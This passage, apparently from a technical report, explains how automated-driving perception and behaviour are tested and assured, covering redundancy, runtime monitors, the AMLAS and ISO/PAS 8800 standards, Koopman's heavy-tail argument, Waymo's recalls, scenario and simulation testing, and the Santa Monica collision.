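*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives the general formula. If each system fails with a small probability *p* and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, both fail with a probability of about *ρp* + *p*². When *ρ* is much larger than *p*, the first term dominates, so redundancy reduces the probability of failure by a factor of only about 1/*ρ*.

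They then measured the correlation between pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or simple photographs. When both networks had the same training data, it was 0.71 for letters and about 0.73 for photographs. Separate training data lowered it to 0.58 and 0.65, while a different network design made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.6, a second network would cut rare failures by less than half. Showing the networks a three-dimensional digit from different sides, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered the correlation further, but not nearly enough. Cameras and radar differ much more than two views of a digit, so the figures don't carry over to cars, but they do mean that a developer who claims independence has to demonstrate it.

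Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that proving a perception system safe enough by direct testing would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, even on their most favourable assumptions about German road deaths and the improvement people expect. Using two independent systems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough for the full reduction takes roughly as many images as testing the whole system directly.

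Braking whenever either system reports a pedestrian reduces misses but increases false alarms. If each system raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, the car brakes for nothing once in 5,000. Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates independent false alarms, but then the car won't brake for a pedestrian that either system misses. Two sensing systems are still a good design, but the developer has to test them together and look hard for conditions in which both fail.

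### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Another safeguard is a monitor that runs while the car drives and flags inputs unlike the training data. SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Because it learned only from the training images, it should rebuild familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, the monitor rejects the detection and the car does not brake.

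The final test shows both what the monitor achieved and what it cost.

| Measure on the final test images | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image runs with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

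Without the monitor, the network raised too many false alarms to pass. With the monitor, SMIRK rejected every cube and pyramid, but misses at close range rose almost eighteenfold. Average precision within 50 metres still fell only from 0.995 to 0.988. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met all its requirements, but for the sequence requirement they applied a looser limit than the one they had written down. With the monitor on, SMIRK does not meet the original limit.

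Across all distances, the monitor caused 2,762 additional misses, and 2,546 of them were of one test figure, the construction worker. The network itself had detected him almost every time. None of the three test figures had been in the training data, but the monitor evidently treated this one as the most unusual. This is a serious weakness, because people who look unusual need protection as much as anyone else.

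SMIRK's monitor has other limits. It could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so the team switched it off within 10 metres. When given the whole image, it detected nightfall or heavy fog but not a strange object, because the background outweighed the difference the object made. It examines only what the detector reports as a pedestrian, so it can't catch pedestrians the detector misses.

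In a car with no driver, it is often safer to slow down for an unidentified object than to reject the detection, although this causes more needless braking. A monitor that recognises fog can also signal that the car is leaving its operating domain. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a broadly similar monitoring framework and claims that it would help developers comply with ISO 26262, which requires independent safety mechanisms that catch enough of the failures. SMIRK suggests that developers should also have to report how many correct detections the monitor rejects.

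The complete SMIRK system passed its simulated drives in the sense that it braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, so even instant detection came too late.

### What the standards ask for

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York and described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). In six stages, the developer establishes what the learned component does within the larger system, writes its safety requirements, justifies the data, trains the component, tests it on data not used in training, and tests it inside the complete system. Each stage ends with an argument that its evidence is good enough. For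 SMIRK, which operates in a nearly empty simulated world, this took 34 separate documents, datasets and test results. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS covers networks that learn from labelled examples before release, so a car that kept learning on the road would need more than AMLAS.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, does a similar job alongside the car standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how ISO/PAS 8800 adds a development cycle for the AI system to the one in ISO 26262. That cycle starts from the safety requirements that the wider design assigns to the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which developers should derive detailed requirements. These include a definition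 of the possible inputs, an analysis of how the AI could fail, and weaknesses discovered in operation.

But ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover the hardest step, which is translating the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the standard assumes developers have already done this, and that nobody has for Level 3 systems. The same gap is why SMIRK used a borrowed figure of 7%. A developer can follow every stage of either method and still test against a number that has little connection to the risk of hitting someone.

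### When there is no perception output

All of these tests need a list of objects to check. An end-to-end network that produces only a path doesn't provide one, so engineers can't measure its miss rate, its position errors or the distance at which it first detects a child. ISO/PAS 8800 can still apply, since it defines an AI system as anything that "utilises one or more AI models", according to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025). The requirements would have to concern the car's behaviour, such as starting to brake at least 35 metres from a standing pedestrian.

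Engineers can test whether the network responds to a pedestrian by running the same simulated scene with and without the pedestrian and comparing the planned paths. If the paths are the same, the test can't show whether the network missed the pedestrian or detected them but had no reason to react. Path tests are therefore informative only for people who should change the car's plan, whereas perception tests can use everyone in the picture. As a result, path tests provide even less evidence about rare groups of people.

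Developers can train the network to produce an object list as an extra output. This makes faults easier to find, but the network might list a cyclist correctly and still choose a path without accounting for the cyclist, so the list is strong evidence only if the planner depends on it.

The redundancy argument also fails if one network processes the data from all the sensors, because there are no longer two separate systems whose failure rates can be multiplied. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that such a network can only be tested directly, which again requires the 1.5 trillion images.

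## Finding and fixing rare situations

An edge case is a situation that is scarce or missing in the training and test data and also hard for the system. A pink lorry is rare but easy, because a detector trained on other lorries will probably find it. Heavy rain at dusk is hard, but it is common enough that ordinary testing should expose the problem. How often a fleet meets a rare situation also depends on how far it drives. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so they would meet a once-in-a-million-miles situation about twice a week.

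Some edge cases involve a rare object, such as a mattress sliding off a roof rack. The car's perception system may miss it, and more training images of odd objects may help. Others are rare combinations of common things, such as a firefighter waving cars back from a hose while the traffic light is green. Engineers can't collect examples of every combination.

In the remaining cases, the software recognises the scene but applies the wrong rule, as can happen with a stopped school bus. Every American state requires traffic in both directions to stop for one on a two-lane road without a median, but the laws differ for wider or divided roads (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Better bus detection won't fix this mistake, and a perception test won't reveal it.

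### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Car behaves safely | Car behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| Developer knows the situation | A pedestrian crosses in daylight | A cyclist rides in heavy rain, and tests have shown that the car reacts late |
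| Developer doesn't know the situation | An odd trailer that the car happens to handle well | A road closure of a type that nobody has tested |

The developer tries to reduce both known and unknown hazards. Engineers can deal with a known hazard by improving the software or by narrowing the operating domain so that the car no longer meets it. They first have to find an unknown hazard through analysis, simulation or driving. Nobody can list the hazards that remain unknown, so the developer has to argue from indirect evidence that the risk from them is acceptably low.

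The sorting applies to one version of the software. An update can turn a situation the car used to handle safely into an unknown hazard, which is how Waymo's trouble with school buses began.

### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that finding and fixing hazards one at a time can stop yielding much improvement. If a few frequent types of situation cause most of the risk, engineers soon find and fix them all. But the risk may have a heavy-tailed distribution, spread over a huge number of types, each so rare that the fleet meets it once or never. Fixing everything the fleet has met then removes very little of the risk.

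Suppose a fleet meets one dangerous situation per million miles, or about 100 in 100 million miles, and all are equally dangerous. The table shows how much risk remains if engineers perfectly fix every type the fleet has met.

| How the risk is spread (invented figures) | Types met in 100 million miles | Risk left after the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 equally common types | 10 | Almost none |
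| Half over 10 types, half over 10,000 | About 60 | About 50% |
| Over 10,000 equally common types | About 100 | About 99% |

In the mixed case, the fixes halve the risk, but another 100 million miles of the same work would remove less than one percentage point more.

The argument is weaker if one repair covers many types of situation. A car that brakes for any solid object in its lane deals with thousands of rare objects, and a network trained on one type of road closure may cope better with others. Such broad repairs probably work best for rare objects. They work less well when stopping is the problem, such as in a flooded junction or in front of an ambulance. Nobody knows the distribution of dangerous situations on the road, so a developer has to estimate how much its fleet has yet to encounter.

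### Estimating how much is still new

One way to do this is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations:

chance that the next situation is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ all observations

If many types of situation have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up yet. In an invented example, a fleet drives 5 million miles and logs 500 situations that its software handled badly. Engineers sort them by type and find 75 types that occur only once. The chance that the next logged situation is of a new type is about 75/500, or 15%. With one logged situation every 10,000 miles, the fleet would meet a new type about every 67,000 miles. At 2 million miles a week, it would meet about 30 new types in the first week.

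For the three distributions in the table above, the estimate would be about 0%, 50% and 99%, the same as the risk left after the fixes. The two match only because the example treats every situation as equally dangerous. In reality, new situations with a 15% chance of occurring could account for much more or much less than 15% of the risk.

The estimate also assumes that each observation is drawn independently from a mix of situations that does not change. The mix changes when a fleet enters a new city, starts driving on freeways or goes through its first winter. Observations that occur in clusters are not independent. On 18 May 2026, for example, seven Waymo cars drove into freeway construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. If engineers count these as seven observations, this type of situation looks common, but if they count the whole night as one observation, the type may have been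 seen only once.

The estimate also depends on what the team counts as a type. Treating a school bus approached from behind, from the front and from a side street as three types will usually produce more types seen only once, which raises the estimate. The log also has to be complete, but a car that drives past a closure sign without recognising it may not flag it. The estimate is therefore more useful as a trend than as a single number. If the same team sorts the logs by the same rules and the share of new types stays at 15% for a year, the fleet is still far from having encountered every type.

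### The repair loop

When a fleet meets a hazard, engineers try to improve how the cars handle it through a cycle of data collection, retraining and testing. They first search the fleet's logs for similar scenes, because one example is too few to train on. Annotators label what each scene contains and, if the car applied the wrong rule, what it should have done. Engineers then add most of the scenes to the training data and retrain the network, or change the rule directly. They keep the remaining scenes for testing.

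The new version then goes through regression testing, in which it drives through a large library of older scenes, recorded or simulated, so that engineers can see whether anything has got worse. If the results are good, the company installs the new version on a few cars and then on the whole fleet. Finally, the company has to check that the fault is gone by counting how often it recurs per encounter with the rare situation.

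That last check takes many encounters. If a fault used to occur once in 1,000 encounters, the fleet needs about 3,000 in a row without it to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate has fallen at all. This could be quick for school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the company's cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. Freeway closures are less common, floods depend on the season, and a citywide power cut may not recur for years.

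### School buses

Waymo's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the change sometimes led the software to treat its own car, stopped for a school bus, as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's testing before the release did not prevent this regression.

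Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. That day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to children who were getting off. A media report about the incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers traced the fault that month, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

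The repair was quick, taking eight weeks from the first known case to the last updated car. Waymo said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin's school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had made the updates, though some may have happened before the rollout was complete.

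That can't explain the later violations. By late January the district had counted 23 since the start of the school year, Blad reports. On 19 December, a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to the bus. On 12 January, another stopped correctly for a bus, then passed it after a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were not active, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The same kind of violation can therefore have several causes, and a software update may remove only one of them.

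In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the recall remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

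Both statements can be true, because all the later incidents may have happened before March. The fix may also have made incidents less frequent without eliminating them. The rollout ended only about three months after the August release, but the query opened almost a year after the rollout. Because the second period was longer and the fleet was growing, most incidents could have happened after the fix even if the rate per encounter had dropped.

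But the lack of citations is weak evidence that the fix worked. Police can cite the company only for violations that someone notices and reports, and most schools close for the summer. A better measure would be how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars have encountered since March and how many of those they passed illegally, which Waymo should be able to work out from its logs. The matter is unresolved. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March.

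Waymo may well be right that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Five other vehicles also passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, and Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States. Doing better than human drivers would meet a target based on the average driver. It is less likely to meet the "careful and competent" standard, or to pass a test of unreasonable risk if the company knows about a fault it could avoid.

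### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going, as Waymo acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Better detection alone would not have prevented this, because the error was in how the car responded to the water it had detected.

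The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. On 6 May it filed a recall covering 3,791 vehicles, describing these limits as an interim remedy while it developed the final one. In its reply, NHTSA (2026) marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report describing it.

Under ISO 21448, a company can deal with a known hazard by narrowing the operating domain. This takes effect at once and avoids the risks of retraining, but it only works if the company can predict where the water will be. After the recall, a Waymo car drove into another flooded street, in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo paused service in five cities that May because of flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi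 service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

On 18 November, during storms in San Francisco, Waymo cars stopped on flooded streets and blocked traffic, and the company paused its service for a day. Besides a rule against entering deep water, a car needs a rule for where to wait.

Waymo suspended Bay Area service again on 23 November, before the next storm, and did not say when it would resume. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) mentions tighter weather limits and plans for further software safeguards in its account of the May recall, but no finished remedy. Keeping the cars off the road protects the public in the meantime, but the fleet then collects no evidence about how they would handle the storm.

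### Freeway construction zones

Waymo has tried more than once to fix how its cars behave in freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars identified and responded to closures.

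On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane. In at least some cases, this happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall in June. The July version of the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles.

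The software update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and allow more remote assistance. It began installing the update on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The return to Bay Area freeways took longer, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected it within days of 30 July.

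About three months later, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. The agency called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

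*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Waymo nevertheless also took its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets, while continuing to test with specialists behind the wheel. The ban was still in force on 23 November. To get it lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

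Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the June repair failed or the cars met a new type of closure. In April the cars missed signs on ramps, and in May they drove between cones. If the Burlingame closure differed from both, incidents may keep revealing new types of closure one at a time, which would fit Koopman's argument. If it resembled the May closures, the repair did not work well enough on the cases it was built for.

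Knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly would help in judging the repair. Three failures in 30 similar closures would mean the repair had achieved little. Three in 30,000 would be a much better record, though the DMV might still object if workers were standing in the lane.

### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at them and blocked streets, and the company had to suspend its service. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), an article on a news aggregator, reports that at least 63 vehicles had to be retrieved manually and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. These figures are second-hand and need confirmation.

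This was a rare combination of common events. Drivers meet a single dead traffic light fairly often, and one robotaxi that hesitates there is a nuisance. When lights fail across a city, they affect many robotaxis at once, and the cars tend to hesitate for the same reason because they run the same software. A test of one car at one dark junction would miss the effect on emergency services, just as separate tests of two sensors miss a failure that affects both at once.

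Waymo resumed service after the power cut, but the recalls for school buses, floods and construction zones do not address this problem. Its cars have since disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, according to CBS News, and they blocked streets again in the November floods. Neither event shows how the fleet would handle another power cut. To test that without waiting for one, Waymo would have to simulate a whole fleet meeting junctions where the traffic lights are out at the same time, including the demand on its remote assistants.

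### Why the crash record missed these faults

Few of these events involved a collision. Waymo reports none in the school bus cases covered by its recall, and none in the November incident on US Route 101. The problem during the power cut was cars blocking the road. A regulator who looked only at crash rates would have seen no reason to act. Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling when the DMV imposed the freeway ban, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

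Peña said that none of the Austin school bus incidents involved a collision, but the behaviour could still be dangerous, and waiting for crash data to show how dangerous would mean waiting for a child to be hit. Even if one violation in eight led to a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 23. The true risk is probably far lower than one in eight, but 23 cases are too few to show it.

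Other kinds of monitoring revealed the faults much sooner. Waymo's own staff found the first known school bus case, cameras on Austin's buses recorded many more, and passengers and bystanders filmed cars in construction zones and floods. Besides crashes, a developer should therefore report traffic violations, entries into closed roads and blocked streets, and how many times its cars met each situation.

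The same numbers are needed to judge a repair. In a conventional recall, the main practical problem is often getting owners to bring in their cars, so the share of vehicles repaired is a useful measure of progress. Waymo owns its fleet and can reach 100% within weeks, but the regulator still needs to know how often the fault recurs with the new software.

A large fleet can collect that evidence about school buses fairly quickly in ordinary service. Collecting it on the road for floods and construction zones takes longer and exposes passengers and road workers to a fault that may remain. Waymo can reduce that exposure by staging closures on a test track and running many variations in simulation before its cars return to the freeway without a driver.

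## Testing by scenario and simulation

A scenario test puts a real or simulated car into a chosen situation and records what the car does. This lets the developer study a freeway closure or a child running into the road as often as necessary, without waiting for the fleet to encounter one.

### From a sentence to a test

A scenario usually starts as a sentence, such as "a car in the next lane cuts in front", which is called a functional scenario. Engineers turn it into a logical scenario by working out which quantities matter and giving each a range. They then pick one value from each range to produce a concrete scenario, which a computer or a track crew can run as a test.

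Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied all these steps to the cut-in at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles. Their two quantities are the gap between the cars when the other car starts to move over and the difference in speed. To find realistic values, they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset of recorded traffic.

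The team graded each combination by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision. If the other car moves in 10 metres ahead while travelling 5 metres per second slower, gentle braking at 1.25 metres per second squared is enough (5² ÷ (2 × 10)). At 5 metres ahead and 8 metres per second slower, the car needs an emergency stop at 6.4 metres per second squared. A case counts as high-risk if it requires harder braking than about 99% of the recorded drivers used, and as infeasible if none of them braked that hard. The team dropped the trivial and infeasible cases and sampled 36 tests from the rest, most densely at the high-risk end. They ran each test three times, and a single collision meant failure.

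Scenarios come from expert lists, traffic or fleet logs, and crash records, and the Mcity team used all of these. It took the 14 driving skills it tested from published lists and the values for the cut-in from recorded traffic, and it used crash statistics to check coverage. The types of crash that the 14 skills cover made up 63.3% of those reported in the surrounding county in 2021. Crash records are an incomplete source of scenarios because they show the mistakes that human drivers make, and software may make different ones.

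The team tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that they don't expect to match commercial ones. It passed the tests for 6 of the 14 skills. It never hit a car that cut in, but it hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs. The team had bypassed perception and given the software the exact position of everything around it, so a failure to detect the pedestrian didn't cause these collisions.

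Basic scenarios like these matter as much as unusual ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A developer who tested only edge cases could miss the causes of most of those crashes.

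### What a closed track adds

A closed-track test shows how a real car brakes on real tyres and whether its own sensors detect the obstacle, whereas a simulation calculates the braking from equations.

The Mcity team tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, against a dummy car that turned left across its path and a dummy child that crossed the road. The dummies rode on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The test system used satellite positioning to track the Tesla and start each dummy at the right moment, but it sent the Tesla no data. The tests therefore covered the car's perception, planning and braking together.

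The Tesla passed all ten tests at about 20 mph, but a system that fails one such test in five would still pass ten in a row about 11% of the time. The team describes the exercise as a demonstration, limited by time and equipment. Because physical tests are slow, a track is more useful for checking a simulator's results than for estimating a failure rate.

To test heavy traffic, the team sent a real Lincoln running Autoware around an otherwise empty track and fed it the positions of simulated vehicles. In one run a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. The same equipment can insert virtual vehicles into the car's camera images to test perception as well, though with artificial images.

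### Importance sampling

Simulated miles are easy to accumulate, but in realistic traffic nearly all of them are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator, then adjusts the estimated crash rate to account for the increase.

In an invented example, other drivers cut in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the software under test crashes in one out of 100 of these cut-ins. It has no other faults, so its true rate is one crash per million miles. The tester wants to see 30 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30% with 90% confidence.

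| | Natural traffic | Traffic with extra cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-ins | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 per 10 miles |
| Crashes in the simulator | 1 per million miles | 1 per 1,000 miles |
| Miles needed for 30 crashes | 30 million | 30,000 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| Estimated crash rate | 30 ÷ 30 million | 30 × 1/1,000 ÷ 30,000 |

If a test makes cut-ins 1,000 times as common as they are in natural traffic, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This weight is the probability of the behaviour in natural traffic divided by its probability in the test. If natural driving gives an estimate of one crash per million miles, the weighted test gives the same estimate with a thousandth of the driving.

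The reduction in test miles depends on knowing which behaviour is dangerous. Suppose the software has a second fault, which causes another crash per million miles when nobody is cutting in, bringing the true rate to two per million. In 30,000 miles there is only about a 3% chance of seeing this fault, so the estimate will usually be half the true rate. If the fault does cause a crash, that crash has a weight of about 1.1 and raises the estimate to 38 per million. The method is still unbiased, meaning that the average over many repetitions would be right, but any one result could be badly wrong.

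In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) applied importance sampling to whole streams of highway traffic. Their simulated drivers normally behave as drivers did in recorded data. Every second, the program scores each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make by multiplying how common it is by the chance that it would lead to a crash. The program then makes the vehicle with the highest score more likely to do something dangerous, while the others drive as usual. It changed under 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car.

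To check the method, the team tested two simulated cars in 400-metre runs through both natural and adversarial traffic. For the same precision, the first car needed 43.9 million runs in natural traffic and 87,400 in adversarial traffic, about 500 times fewer. The second needed 141 million and 23,200, about 6,000 times fewer. The second car crashed in 4.6% of its adversarial runs. After reweighting, this gave a rate of one crash per 1.54 million miles, which agreed with the natural simulation. The rates for each type of crash also agreed, within the precision of the test.

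But the danger scores come from a stand-in model of the tested car, because an outside tester usually doesn't know how the real software will react. A fault that the stand-in lacks, like the second one in the invented example, may get no extra testing. The chosen vehicle still behaves naturally part of the time, which partly guards against wrong scores.

Feng, Liu and colleagues published a faster version in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the simulated drivers only on safety-critical moments, leaving out the long stretches of uneventful driving. They claim this speeds up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, a factor of 10,000. The team checked the method in simulation and with real cars driving among virtual traffic on an urban track and a highway track.

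These checks show that the shortcut works, but not that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic in every important respect. For example, the study largely left out weather. The researchers dealt mainly with moving objects and road geometry, according to Bates in *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, a report by the study's public funder.

The approach can also find faults that nobody has written a scenario for. When Liu and colleagues ran Autoware for about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, they estimated one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. In one small roundabout, the software got stuck planning a path around another vehicle, but only when the two were in a particular relative position. The team reported the fault and the developers fixed it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light, because its prediction component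 ignored traffic lights and predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Developers can also test driving software by simulating real fatal crashes with the software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes such a test for Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where the company's robotaxis operated. Waymo's researchers collected every fatal crash there from 2008 to 2017 and left out those that its cars would not face, such as crashes outside their operating domain. They reconstructed the rest and simulated how Waymo's software would have driven.

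This gave 72 crashes. Many involved two vehicles, so the software took each role in turn, for a total of 91 simulations, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its self driving cars could have prevented fatal crashes*. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reports that the software prevented 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The only crashes it neither avoided nor made less severe were those in which another vehicle hit it from behind, according to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International.

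The software cannot be drunk and is programmed to obey traffic law, so most of these crashes would never have begun. Scanlon and colleagues note that it prevented them without any urgent evasive manoeuvre. This is a real benefit of automation, but the perfect score shows little about how the software copes in an emergency.

The responding role is a better test of that. But only 20 of the simulations involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and Waymo carried out the whole study on its own software. All the crashes also came from human driving, so replaying them can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

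### A model of an attentive driver

A figure such as 82% is hard to judge without knowing how many of the same crashes a good human driver would have avoided. Waymo therefore built NIEON, a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. No real person drives like this all the time, so the model's reactions set a higher standard than the average driver's.

Waymo tests its software in simulated emergencies that another road user starts, and the standard it must meet is a model of an attentive human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company compares the software with the model on collisions in general and on those that cause injury. The model's response time comes from a statistical distribution fitted to human drivers who were looking at the road, and Waymo can make the test stricter by choosing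 a faster response. The benchmark for conflicts with vehicles uses a slower response than the one for conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

The model starts from the speed and position that Waymo's software had when the conflict began, so both are tested in the same emergency. This is sensible for comparing how well they avoid a collision, but it doesn't measure how well a careful driver stays out of emergencies, for example by slowing down beside a row of parked cars.

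### The Santa Monica collision

This limitation matters in a collision in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign near her school. She moved quickly into the road between that vehicle and a large SUV in front of it. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph, in clear weather on a dry road. It braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

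Waymo said the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company said that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Peer review of the model does not verify this particular calculation. The impact speed is also Waymo's figure, as the NTSB's preliminary account gives none.

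If Waymo's numbers are right, its car did much better than the model once the girl appeared. The model's impact at 14 mph would have had more than five times the energy of the car's at 6 mph. With hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, starting to brake about 0.3 seconds earlier would account for the difference in speed.

A careful driver might already have been going more slowly, because other children and a crossing guard were nearby and the row of stopped vehicles could hide a child. The model also starts at 17 mph, so it can't test this objection.

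Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the starting speed from which the car would have stopped before reaching the girl. Steady braking over a fixed distance lowers the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph lowers it by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225. A car starting at 15 mph would therefore have stopped in time if the girl had appeared at the same distance and the car had reacted and braked in the same way. The model driver reacts later and would have needed a lower starting speed, but 10 mph would have been low enough.

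The car was within the 25 mph limit at the point of impact, but the limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet earlier. A driver obeying both limits could have been doing 17 mph there, though a careful driver could well have been slower. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The agency also planned to examine how the software is meant to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to posted limits. The NTSB is investigating separately and, as of September 2026, had not determined a probable cause.

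### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper by Mobileye researchers, proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), an attempt to define careful driving mathematically in advance. The researchers accept that no car can avoid every crash, since another driver can always run into it, so they aim for a car that never causes one. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas. One of them, to be careful where visibility is limited, applies directly to a street like the one in Santa Monica.

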